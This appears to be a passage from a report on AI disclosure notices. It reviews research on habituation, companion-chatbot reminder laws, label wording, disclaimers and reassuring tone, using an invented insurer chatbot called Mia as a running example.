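People respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A customer who sees the same AI notice at the top of every chat stops taking it in. The 13 people in the German survey who clicked out of habit are a small example of this.

Some invented figures illustrate how habituation interacts with position. Suppose that 70% of customers notice a prominent disclosure the first time it appears, and that each later showing is only 70% as likely as the one before to catch the attention of someone who has missed it so far. The chance falls to 49% at the second showing and 34% at the third, so 90% of customers have noticed the disclosure at least once after three showings. If only 20% notice a faint line the first time, the same calculation gives 38% after three showings, far below the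 70% who notice a prominent disclosure shown once. Among real customers the share would be lower still, because those who overlook a line once are likely to be the sort who overlook it again.

A badge that stays on screen has a similar weakness. Customers who wonder whether they are talking to an AI can check it at any time, but because it never changes, they soon stop noticing it.

The Commission tries to limit how often notices appear so that they remain effective. It expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases, but asks for additional notices in particular situations.

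| Occasion | What the Commission expects |
|---|---|
| A person starts a session | A notice at the start |
| The user asks whether this is an AI, or seems to be confused about it | A notice at that point |
| A phone call is interrupted, or the system changes its role | A spoken reminder, where appropriate |
| An AI agent carries out a task for someone | A notice to that person at key steps, such as authorising or reporting |
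| The users are vulnerable, the subject is sensitive or misleading users is a particular risk | Periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" |

The Commission's examples for the last row include children and elderly people, users who may be in distress, and companion chatbots that people may grow attached to. They also include financial, legal and health advice, complaint handling, and insurance. Mia would therefore probably need periodic reminders as well as a greeting. The Commission doesn't say how often, so the insurer could choose every ten messages or every hour.

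The notice in the second row is the least likely to cause habituation, because it appears when the customer wants to know. If she types "Is there a real person I can talk to?", a plain answer from Mia will probably tell her more than a fifth banner would. An inspector can also check the answer easily by typing the same question.

### Reminders on companion chatbots

In New York, a companion chatbot must remind its user at least every three hours that it is a machine and "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*. California passed a similar law in October 2025, aimed more narrowly at minors.

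A fixed interval is easy to enforce and leaves the company no excuse for forgetting, but it is rather blunt. Someone who chats for two hours every evening may never reach three hours, while someone who talks through the night receives several reminders whatever the conversation is about. Besides identifying the system, New York's required notice tells users something that follows from that identity. This could be news to a person who knows she is talking to software but believes that it misses her when she is away.

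Lawmakers justify the reminders on the theory that people become dependent on an AI companion because they forget what it is, and that a reminder corrects this. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute this theory in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

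Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become strongly attached anyway. These users would learn nothing from a reminder. More recently, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to their conversations despite knowing that the other party was artificial.

They then argue that the reminder could strengthen the attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them, tease them or gossip about them at school or work. Reminding them of this might encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to create closeness. Confiding also carries a privacy risk because, as Campos-Castillo told Higley, companion platforms don't have the confidentiality duties of therapists. Milwaukee's public radio station, WUWM, reported the same concern.

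The researchers worry most about people who are already lonely. Users who get comfort from a chatbot can also feel sad that it is artificial, and a reminder may deepen that sadness when they rely on the comfort most. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo told Higley about two teenagers who regularly talked to chatbots before they died. Both had written in their notebooks about "shifting", an online community's term for moving to another reality. She said it is unclear whether interest in such communities led to risky chatbot use, or whether stress and mental health struggles caused both.

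Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts and are probably less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they call for research into when to send or pause them. They infer their argument largely from studies of attachment and confiding, and they don't report an experiment comparing users who received reminders with users who did not. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no such experiment on companion chatbots and no published reply to their paper, so there is no direct evidence for either the harm they fear or the benefit lawmakers expect.

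Some findings weaken the claim that users always know they are talking to an AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, reports that some users had trouble recalling whether a conversation they remembered had been with a chatbot or a human. Users also took the chatbot's memory and stable personality as evidence of a continuing social partner. A reminder might help a teenager who loses track, even if it does nothing for an adult who never forgot.

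Attachment also develops slowly, which counts against relying on a single notice at the start. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week experiment in which researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 percentage points and the sharing of personal matters by 6.7, and the effects grew over the weeks. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. The experiment did not test notices, but its results suggest that a company can do more about attachment by changing how the chatbot talks than by showing users a notice every three hours.

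A trial of reminders would be feasible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) has already followed 183 people over time to study the social effects of companion chatbots. A similar trial could compare users who get no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, and reminders timed for calm moments. It would have to measure attachment and distress as well as knowledge, because most participants would know from the start that they were talking to a machine.

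The rules differ in how much freedom they give companies to avoid sending a reminder while a user is in distress. The Commission recommends "context-aware" disclosures for AI companions and sets no interval, so a provider could hold a reminder back. New York's rule lets a company send a reminder early but not delay it beyond three hours. The company could still avoid the worst moments by sending one sooner, during small talk, and the system it needs anyway for detecting suicidal messages could help it choose the time.

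## The words of the notice

For chatbots, the Commission rejects a few wordings, such as "assistant" on its own, but leaves companies many accurate ones to choose from. The insurer could write "AI system", "AI assistant", "automated chat" or "chat powered by AI", and customers may not understand them all in the same way. Researchers have mostly tested the wording of labels for AI-made images and news articles. Their results are still relevant to chatbot notices, because both depend on what people think "AI" means.

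### Terms for AI content

In a 2023 working paper, Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues compared nine terms in a survey of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, each participant got one term, read descriptions of 20 types of content and decided whether the term applied to each.

People applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" mostly to AI content, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" mostly to content that might mislead, whether or not AI had made it. "Edited" and "synthetic" matched neither group well, so a company that labels its images "synthetic" is using an accurate word that many people may not understand. Age, education and familiarity with AI made little difference, but language did. Chinese speakers associated the word "artificial" with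 human involvement, while speakers of English, Portuguese and Spanish took it to mean automation. A company that runs one chatbot across the EU therefore learns little about how people understand its Polish notice by testing the English one.

People may understand a term correctly and still draw unsupported conclusions from it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with one of several labels. Participants stated how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

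In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27, enough to move them to about the 39th. "AI-generated" had no clear effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post, but the three labels without the letters "AI" reduced sharing and liking. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI disclosure with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

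Participants found the AI labels the most helpful for understanding how the image was made. They said the labels also helped them somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although "AI-generated" doesn't indicate that. They happened to be right, because every image in the experiments was misleading. An experiment with only misleading images can't show whether the labels made people better at judging content or more suspicious of anything labeled.

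In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 American and British participants rated true and false headlines that came from humans or AI. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and participants' willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether it came from a human or AI. Participants did not take the label to mean "false", but it made them more skeptical of true headlines too, just as the warning made the invented customers follow less of Mia's advice, both good and bad.

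Labels can also distort how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims with human-made images. Participants had treated a picture's origin as evidence of whether the claim was true.

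People also tend to believe the label, whether or not it is correct. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten label designs on 911 people in August 2024. Each participant saw eight images, four of them real, all with the same label. Every design made people more inclined to think that AI had created or altered the images. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture had the strongest effect, with an average of 3.5 on a five-point scale, although they were wrong for half of the pictures.

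People most trusted a longer description of the image's origin that didn't mention AI, modelled on an industry standard called Content Credentials. It scored 3.44 out of 5, while "Made with AI" scored lowest at 3.22. A company could therefore choose a different label depending on whether it tested for trust in the label or for belief that the picture came from AI. The differences were small, though. The design explained only about 0.6% of the variation in belief, and only 62 people saw the most trusted label. Gamage and colleagues also dropped participants who answered a question about the label's content incorrectly, so the results cover only people who had paid attention to the label.

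### What people assume when the label is short

The label "AI-generated" doesn't specify how much of the work the AI did. In a second study, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition before they judged the headlines. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the weakest definition said that AI had only improved clarity and style, and the strongest said that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Scepticism appeared only among people who got the strong definition or none at all. Without a definition, people apparently assumed that AI had done everything.

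Other wordings lead readers to different guesses. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* describes a study of news bylines that credited an article either to AI or to a writer working with AI. Most readers did not think the AI had acted independently, and they came up with a wide range of explanations of how it and a human writer had worked together. A publisher whose editor only glanced at an AI-written article could take advantage of this by using the word "with" in the byline.

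However, a milder word may not restore trust by itself, since "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI" on Long and colleagues' health posts. Altay and Gilardi's weak definition removed the scepticism, but participants read it as an explanation beforehand, and a badge has no room for an explanation.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into the same ambiguity in 2024 when it began labeling photos "Made with AI". Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* reports that people who had used an AI tool for minor edits, such as extending a background, complained that the label on their pictures was punitive. Meta changed the label to "AI info", which Gamage and colleagues note doesn't specify whether someone used AI to edit an image or to create it from scratch. The new label no longer overstates what AI did to a retouched photo, but it gives viewers less information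 about a fabricated one.

People who post content have reasons to prefer a vague disclosure, or none. LeeYouk interviewed a producer of finance content who used AI to extend magazine images so they fit the layout. The producer had not disclosed this, partly because they worried that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

The insurer's chatbot, Mia, writes every reply itself, so customers who assume full automation are correct. The plain sentence "You are interacting with an AI system" probably gives them the right picture, and softer wordings are more likely to mislead them. A customer who reads "Our team, now with AI" would know that AI is involved but might still believe that an employee approves each answer.

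The effect of the same words also depends on what people have just read about AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested this in mid-2024 on a random sample of 3,861 British adults (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It didn't measurably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

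A random half of the participants read a short, neutral description of generative AI and its use in journalism before they read the article. They reacted less strongly to the label than the other participants did, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to react more strongly. The reported figures imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the description and about 0.08 points among those who had. Perhaps the description made AI seem ordinary, so the label was less surprising. A company could get the same effect by putting a friendly paragraph about its technology before the notice, without changing the notice.

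Most people who saw the description had heard little or nothing about generative AI. As more people use it, the loss of credibility measured in these experiments may shrink even if companies keep the same wording. Results from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

### How much detail to give

A longer notice might help if short labels leave people guessing. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a full paragraph. For articles that AI had largely written, the one-line version was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed version listed what the AI had done, including story development, writing and factual synthesis. It also said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

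The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read eight more with one-line disclosures, and the other read eight with detailed ones. Participants rated each article for fairness, bias and accuracy, and could spend a token to see its original source. After every four articles they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

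| Disclosure | Average trust in an article (3 to 15) | Articles whose source people checked | Decisions to subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| One line | 10.4 | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 45.9% | 27.8% |

People who saw detailed disclosures checked more sources than people who saw none, but they trusted the articles slightly less and subscribed less often. Trust fell for lifestyle articles and barely moved for political ones. Still, in interviews, 22 of the 34 people included in the final analysis preferred the detailed version, and 11 preferred the single line.

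The study is too small to settle much. The subscription rates imply groups of 16 and 18 people, so one person's decision changes a group's rate for a session by about six percentage points. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so some of the extra checking may reflect growing familiarity with the tokens. Eight people said they spent a token because they had reached the last article. Interest in the topic was a more common reason for checking than distrust.

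The results still show how trust scores can mislead a company that uses them to judge its notice. Suppose the insurer compares the plain sentence with a longer greeting that also says how to reach a person and that Mia recommends only the insurer's own policies. If customers react as these readers did, the longer greeting will lower trust and sales, but more customers will open the policy document to check what Mia told them. The insurer would drop the longer greeting, even though the checking is the best sign that customers used it.

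A disclosure may score higher on trust if it is vague. The one-line disclosure for lightly edited articles said that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". One participant doubted their mother would know what to make of that phrase. Readers who can't tell what the AI did have little reason to lower their rating, which may be partly why the single line scored as well as no disclosure.

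By contrast, a much larger experiment found that adding detail increased confidence in the news organisation. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a test with 3,995 people, run with the political communication researcher Benjamin Toff. Some participants saw only that a news organisation had used AI. Others also learned how it had used AI, that a human had reviewed the result, and why it had chosen to use AI. Confidence rose with each addition, though it was highest among people who saw no label or a label denying any use of AI.

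The two findings may be compatible, because "detail" meant different information in each study. Trusting News included modest uses of AI, such as transcribing interviews, where an explanation can calm a reader who feared something worse. Prajod and colleagues' paragraph for largely AI-written articles confirmed that AI had done most of the work. The larger sample deserves more weight on whether explanations generally reassure people, but neither experiment tested whether readers became better at telling accurate articles from inaccurate ones.

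A company can also choose which details to give. LeeYouk cites work by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images, in which people responded more favourably when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. If both reasons are true, the company can mention only privacy.

Social media companies seem to lose little by adding detail to AI labels. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that adding detail to labels on AI images made the labels seem more transparent but did not change how much people engaged with the images.

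Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants wanted a compromise, with a short notice and further details a click away. But few people may open those details. In a second Trusting News experiment, with 2,008 people, more than 80% noticed disclosures in the sidebar or at the bottom of an article, but only 44% noticed those that appeared when the reader moved the pointer over a label. For translated articles, only 26% did. Details behind an icon reach only some readers, so the facts that matter most to a decision belong in the short notice itself.

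### Disclaimers about a chatbot's limits

A notice can warn that a system makes mistakes, as well as identify it. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested such a warning on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems.

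The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more. Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on what they had read, but the effect was still not significant among those who passed.

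This doesn't show that the disclaimer had no effect. The study had a 92% chance of detecting the equivalent of a 0.3 standard deviation difference between the two groups, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth finding. The measured differences were about 0.14 for trustworthiness and 0.12 for credibility. Wittenberg and colleagues found a fall of 0.14 significant because they had more than twice as many people in each group. So the disclaimer may have had an effect about as large as the label's, which a study of this size would often miss.

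The result also doesn't show whether the disclaimer protected anyone. Everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct, so trusting it less would not have made people better informed. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, which protected people in one of two tasks, appeared after the advice and asked them to verify it. Greussing and colleagues' disclaimer appeared before the conversation and described the training data. An instruction that people can act on may work better than a general statement about data quality, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

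The usual disclaimers are closer to the general kind. In January 2026, ChatGPT's disclaimer was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." It includes an instruction, but people still have to work out which information is important and how to check it. For Mia, a more useful sentence might be "Check the flood cover in section 4 of your policy before you buy."

### What plain language can and cannot do

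Privacy law has called for plain language for years, but privacy notices show that familiar words can still mislead. "Private browsing" is a plain term, yet many users overestimate its protection, probably because they expect "private" to mean what it does in ordinary life. Similarly, "assistant" or "adviser" in an AI notice could lead people to expect from the AI what human assistants and advisers owe them.

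Better wording mainly helps people who read the notice, and even paid participants skip notices. Prajod and colleagues told their 40 participants to read the disclosure before the article, but six still mentioned missing or not reading at least one. Shortening a notice reduces the effort of reading it but may also make it easier to overlook. In the first Trusting News experiment, people were less likely to notice a bare statement that AI was used than a longer label with the reasons and the human review.

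This limits the benefit of good wording. If the insurer reworded the notice so that every reader understood it, 239 of Mia's 1,000 invented customers would use it instead of 203. Making the original notice easier to spot would raise the number further, to 262.

Understanding a notice also changes people's choices only when the information bears on those choices. Wang and colleagues' label made an article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy, and Gamage and colleagues' labels changed what people believed about images but not whether they would share them. By contrast, the shoppers in Acquisti and colleagues' account who paid more for better privacy could compare sellers and buy from a different one. Knowing that Mia is software does not help a customer judge whether another insurer's policy would suit her better.

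## Reassuring and promotional tone

A company can print the Commission's required sentence word for word and still change how customers respond to it by adding reassurance or sales talk. The insurer might write, "You are interacting with an AI system. Mia knows our policies inside out and answers most questions in seconds." Customers who read both sentences learn that Mia is software and immediately get a reason not to mind. If the second sentence removes whatever caution the first one produced, customers will treat Mia as they would have without the notice, even though the insurer has complied with the law.

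### The trust that disclosure costs

Companies have a motive to add reassuring or promotional language to AI disclosures, because disclosing AI use tends to reduce people's trust in them. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trust someone less once that person discloses having used AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or required, so companies can't count on a legal mandate to prevent the loss.

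*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined why disclosure lowers trust. In written interviews, people voiced three doubts about those who use AI: their way of working seemed abnormal, they seemed less committed to the job, and the result seemed less like their own judgement. In an experiment with short written scenarios, disclosure made the work seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and then less authentic, and this lowered trust. A second experiment confirmed the pattern.

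These doubts are separate from the quality of the work. In the researchers' example, a human resources manager discloses that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Her colleagues may trust her less even if the list is as good as one she would have drawn up alone. Schilke and Reimann warn that this penalty encourages people to hide their use of AI and falls only on those who follow the rules.

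These experiments measured trust in people who use AI, whereas the insurer's customers deal with the AI directly. The closest parallel is customers' trust in the insurer for using Mia. The insurer could write a reassurance for each doubt: "Like most insurers, we now use AI", "Our team works around the clock for you" and "We stand behind every answer". A customer might find all three comforting and still not know how often Mia is wrong.

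With chatbots, the penalty for disclosure depends on what the customer has at stake. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2021) reported two experiments that simulated customer service chats. The first varied how much the service mattered to the customer. Where it mattered a lot, disclosure lowered trust in the chatbot, which in turn made customers less inclined to stay with the company. The second varied whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem. When it failed, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more inclined to stay than customers who didn't. The researchers' explanation is that people look harder for a cause when something goes wrong, and disclosure lets them attribute the failure to the chatbot.

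Both reactions could be sensible. Customers have reason to be more careful when more is at stake. A customer who knows that a machine failed can ask for an employee, while one who thinks an employee failed may give up on the whole company. So a company with an unreliable chatbot has a selfish reason to disclose clearly, even though disclosure reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. But Mozafari and colleagues measured trust and loyalty, not whether customers got better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

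### Adding a claim to the notice

The same three researchers also looked for a way to avoid the penalty. *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma* (2021) compares customers' trust in a chatbot under four conditions:

- the company does not disclose that it is a chatbot;
- the company discloses this and adds nothing;
- the company discloses this and adds information about the chatbot's expertise;
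- the company discloses this and adds information about its weaknesses.

The bare disclosure lowered trust, but adding information about either the chatbot's expertise or its weaknesses reduced the loss. The researchers call this selective self-presentation, a term from the study of communication through screens, where people can choose which sides of themselves to show. Here the company chooses what to show about its chatbot.

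It is odd that both additions worked, because customers who simply applied what they read would have trusted the chatbot more after learning about its expertise and less after learning about its weaknesses. One possible explanation is that trust has several parts. Mozafari and colleagues define it as willingness to rely on a partner's competence, honesty and good intentions. Admitting weaknesses may lower customers' confidence in competence but raise their confidence in honesty, so that a company gains by looking candid. Or customers may have liked getting any explanation, just as the prominent privacy policy that Acquisti and colleagues describe changed behaviour regardless of its content.

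Customers who read about the chatbot's weaknesses had information the others lacked, so they may well have been better informed. But their trust scores don't show whether they were informed or only reassured. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask customers what the chatbot could and couldn't do, and compare the replies with its real performance. They would also have needed the chatbot to give some wrong answers, to see whether customers still followed them. The most telling addition would be a false claim of expertise, because if it restored as much trust as a true one, customers would be responding to the tone.

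An invented example shows how much a trust score can mislead. Suppose Mia answers 90% of questions about flood cover correctly but only 40% of those about claim deadlines, and customers ask about each equally often. Within a topic, customers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they follow both at the same rate. As before, customers handle an answer properly when they follow a right one or reject a wrong one.

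| What customers read | Follow on flood cover | Follow on deadlines | Average | Handled properly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 70% | 70% | 70% | 56 |
| "You are interacting with an AI system" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 53 |
| The same, plus "Mia knows our policies inside out" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 56 |
| The same, plus "Mia often gets claim deadlines wrong" | 70% | 30% | 50% | 60 |

The boast restores all the average trust that the bare notice lost, but it leaves customers exactly where they would have been with no notice. The specific admission produces the lowest trust but the best decisions. A vaguer admission, such as "Mia is still learning", would not have the same effect, because customers could not tell which answers to doubt.

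### Hopeful articles and machine-like wording

A company can also set the tone without making claims about its own chatbot, for example by placing a hopeful article about AI next to the chat. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments, run in Germany in August 2025, on how much such surroundings matter.

In the first, 862 people read a short news article about a study in which an AI chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. One version stressed progress and benefits to society, and the other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who is accountable. The article also described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective) or neither. Participants then rated AI on seven-point scales.

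Silva Luna and colleagues report that progress framing raised trust by 0.43 points and machine-like wording raised it by 0.48. In their model, the first figure applies only to readers who saw no special description of the chatbot, and the second only to readers of the risk article. Adding their coefficients gives the trust score for each of the six versions, relative to the risk article with no special description, for a reader with average experience of AI.

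| Article | No description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Stressed progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Every version with a reassurance gained between 0.3 and 0.5 points, and two reassurances did no better than one. The descriptions mattered most to people who had just read about the dangers, although the researchers had expected them to work best in a positive article. A few words about precision and objectivity brought those readers' trust up to the level of people who had read only good news, even though all the warnings were still there. An insurer that must publish a warning could soften it in much the same way without removing a word.

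The machine-like wording seems to have worked through what researchers call the machine heuristic, the expectation that machines are systematic and accurate. Readers of that wording held this expectation more strongly, and those who held it more strongly trusted AI more. This is a little surprising given Mozafari and colleagues' results. A company's admission that the other party is a machine lowers trust, but presenting that fact as a strength can raise it.

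In the second experiment, 868 participants used a chatbot instead of reading about one. They first read an article about AI and labour shortages, in a version that emphasised either progress or risk. They then chatted with a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer. Half used "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and the others used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a concise, factual style.

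This time, the article's framing had no measurable overall effect on trust. Progress framing made people less afraid of AI, and lower fear was associated with higher trust, but this indirect effect raised trust by only about 0.05 points. Participants also no longer trusted the machine-like InfoBot reliably more than Kai, though they felt a stronger one-sided bond with Kai, by 0.54 points. Kai's human-like manner raised trust by making it seem more present, but something else about the design lowered trust by a similar amount.

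Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people who read about AI judge it by its accuracy, while people who chat with it judge it as they would a conversation partner. That may be right, but the experiments differed in more than format. In the first, the article described the kind of chatbot that readers then judged. In the second, the article was about jobs, and people then judged a chatbot that explained brain implants. The framing may have had less effect there because the article was about something else. The insurer's boast about Mia describes the chatbot that people are talking to, and neither experiment tested that combination.

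Participants who scored higher on "AI competence", an index of attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it, trusted AI more in both experiments. Tone still affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. Some of the link between competence and trust is to be expected, because the index counts liking AI as part of competence.

Many participants also seem to have answered carelessly. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three quarters of the respondents, and they loosened it before analysing the data. Careless answers usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the true effects among attentive readers may be larger.

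### Reassurance in privacy notices

Trust ratings are only opinions, but privacy researchers have also measured what personal information people disclose after reading a reassuring notice. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Idris Adjerid and colleagues ran two such experiments with simple privacy notices.

The first experiment held the risk of disclosure constant but made the same protection look better or worse than what had come before, and this comparison affected what people disclosed. The second placed a simple misdirection, such as a short distraction, between the notice and the decision. This weakened the notice's influence without changing the risk. *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), a companion article, concludes that whoever designs a notice can control its effect almost at will through framing or misdirection.

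Acquisti and colleagues describe a later experiment that makes the comparison effect easier to follow. Participants gave demographic details and their email address, read an assurance about how well the researchers would protect their answers, and then answered sensitive questions. In a second round, they read a new assurance and answered more questions. The promised protection went from weak to strong for some participants, from strong to weak for others, and stayed the same for the rest.

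People with strong protection in both rounds revealed about as much as people with weak protection in both, so they apparently had no independent idea of how much protection was enough. But in the second round, those whose protection had improved revealed much more than those whose protection had declined. An insurer could use this by announcing that "Mia is now more accurate than ever". That may be true of a chatbot that used to be wrong half the time and is now wrong a third of the time, but a customer with nothing else to judge it by will probably assume that the improved chatbot is a good one.

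Studies disagree on how strongly such comparisons affect real decisions. *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, 2018) compared people's predicted choices with their actual ones. Real differences in protection mattered less in actual choices than in hypothetical ones, while relative differences mattered more. People may therefore overestimate how much the facts influence them and underestimate how much presentation does. But when *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making* (Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) repeated the research with German students, relative changes affected only hypothetical choices, and real differences in protection did not affect actual choices either. Hermes and colleagues suspect that their students cared more about privacy than the original American participants and withheld information whatever the notice promised. Until this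 is settled, the comparison effect is a risk to test for in AI notices, but it doesn't justify assuming that every upbeat comparison misleads.

A field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives firmer evidence about the effect of irrelevant reassurance. Researchers distributed Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates and told a random selection of them about encryption, which had little bearing on the privacy choice they faced. They expected this to make students more protective of their privacy, but it made them less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever privacy preferences they had stated. The equivalent for Mia would be "Your chat is securely encrypted", which could be true, and the customer might care about it, but it has no bearing on whether Mia's advice about flood damage is right.

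A feeling of control can have the same effect. In another experiment that Acquisti and colleagues recount, students answered questions about matters such as theft. Those who had to tick a box before the researchers could publish their answers admitted to more than those whose answers would be published anyway, and those who ticked a box for each question admitted to more still. The boxes gave them little real control. The insurer's line "You can ask for a human adviser at any time" may have a similar effect. Customers should know they can do this, but some may check Mia's answers less because they feel they could check them with a person.

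Explicit reassurance can also backfire. Acquisti and colleagues describe a study in which students answered incriminating questions on either an official-looking university website that promised anonymity and confidentiality or an amateurish one. Other people rated the official site much safer, yet the students admitted to considerably more on the amateurish one. The promises probably reminded students of the risks of answering. According to *Psychology of Privacy*, a set of online notes on marketing research, Brough and colleagues (2022) argue that privacy notices can make customers feel more vulnerable, much as bulletproof glass at a shop counter makes people think about robbery.

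A line like "Don't worry, our AI is completely safe" might make customers warier than a plain disclosure would. If so, a company that tests its notices would find this out and replace the promise with a cheerful "Hi, I'm Mia!", which relaxes people without bringing up danger. An inspector looking for false claims would find nothing wrong with the greeting, because it makes no claim.

### Does reassurance correct a prejudice?

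Companies can argue that a bare notice is misleading because the word "AI" triggers customers' unfair prejudice against machines, and that a friendly notice corrects this by giving some context about what the chatbot does well. As evidence, they can point to the sales made by Luo and colleagues' undisclosed chatbots and to an experiment that Mozafari and colleagues cite. It was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Bots were better at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage once players learned that they were bots, and the players did not get over their bias.

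The argument has probably become stronger since those experiments, because customers who remember the scripted chatbots of 2019 may well underrate a modern one. A notice that makes them reject good advice doesn't help them. In the invented table, customers handled three fewer answers properly with the bare notice than with no notice.

Calibrating trust is harder than raising it, though, because a general compliment applies equally to all of Mia's answers and at best corrects the average level of trust. Suppose a reassuring sentence undoes the effect of the earlier invented warning, so that customers again follow 20 points more of both her correct and her wrong advice. If Mia is right 90% of the time, they handle more answers properly. If she is right only 30% of the time, the number they handle properly falls from 60 to 52 out of 100. Customers don't know which of these cases they are in.

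The people Schilke and Reimann interviewed had doubts about commitment and about whose judgement they were getting, whereas the talk of prejudice assumes that customers' doubts are about accuracy. A customer who is wary of Mia because Mia sells only the insurer's policies isn't prejudiced, and praising Mia's precision doesn't answer her objection, though it may make her forget it. People also don't seem to hold one fixed prejudice that a notice could correct. The German readers trusted AI more when the article called the chatbot precise and objective, so they had a favourable stereotype of machines too, which a few words could evoke. A company that writes its own notice can choose whether to evoke the favourable stereotype or the unfavourable one.

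One way to tell context from reassurance is to ask whether a company with a worse chatbot could truthfully write the same sentence. "Mia is here to help" would suit any chatbot, unlike "Mia answered 92 of 100 test questions about flood cover correctly." The second sentence is also good advertising, so a company with a reliable chatbot loses little by using it, and customers could adjust their trust to Mia's measured performance. The insurer could still quote only the topic on which Mia does best, and it would choose the test questions itself.

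## Buttons, defaults and human-like design around the notice

Besides the notice itself, the insurer controls the buttons beside it, what happens when a customer does nothing, and the face or voice that delivers the message. People respond to all of these together, so two companies can print the same accurate sentence and get very different results. The best evidence again comes from cookie banners, because researchers can keep a banner's text fixed and change only what surrounds it.

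### Hiding the refusal button

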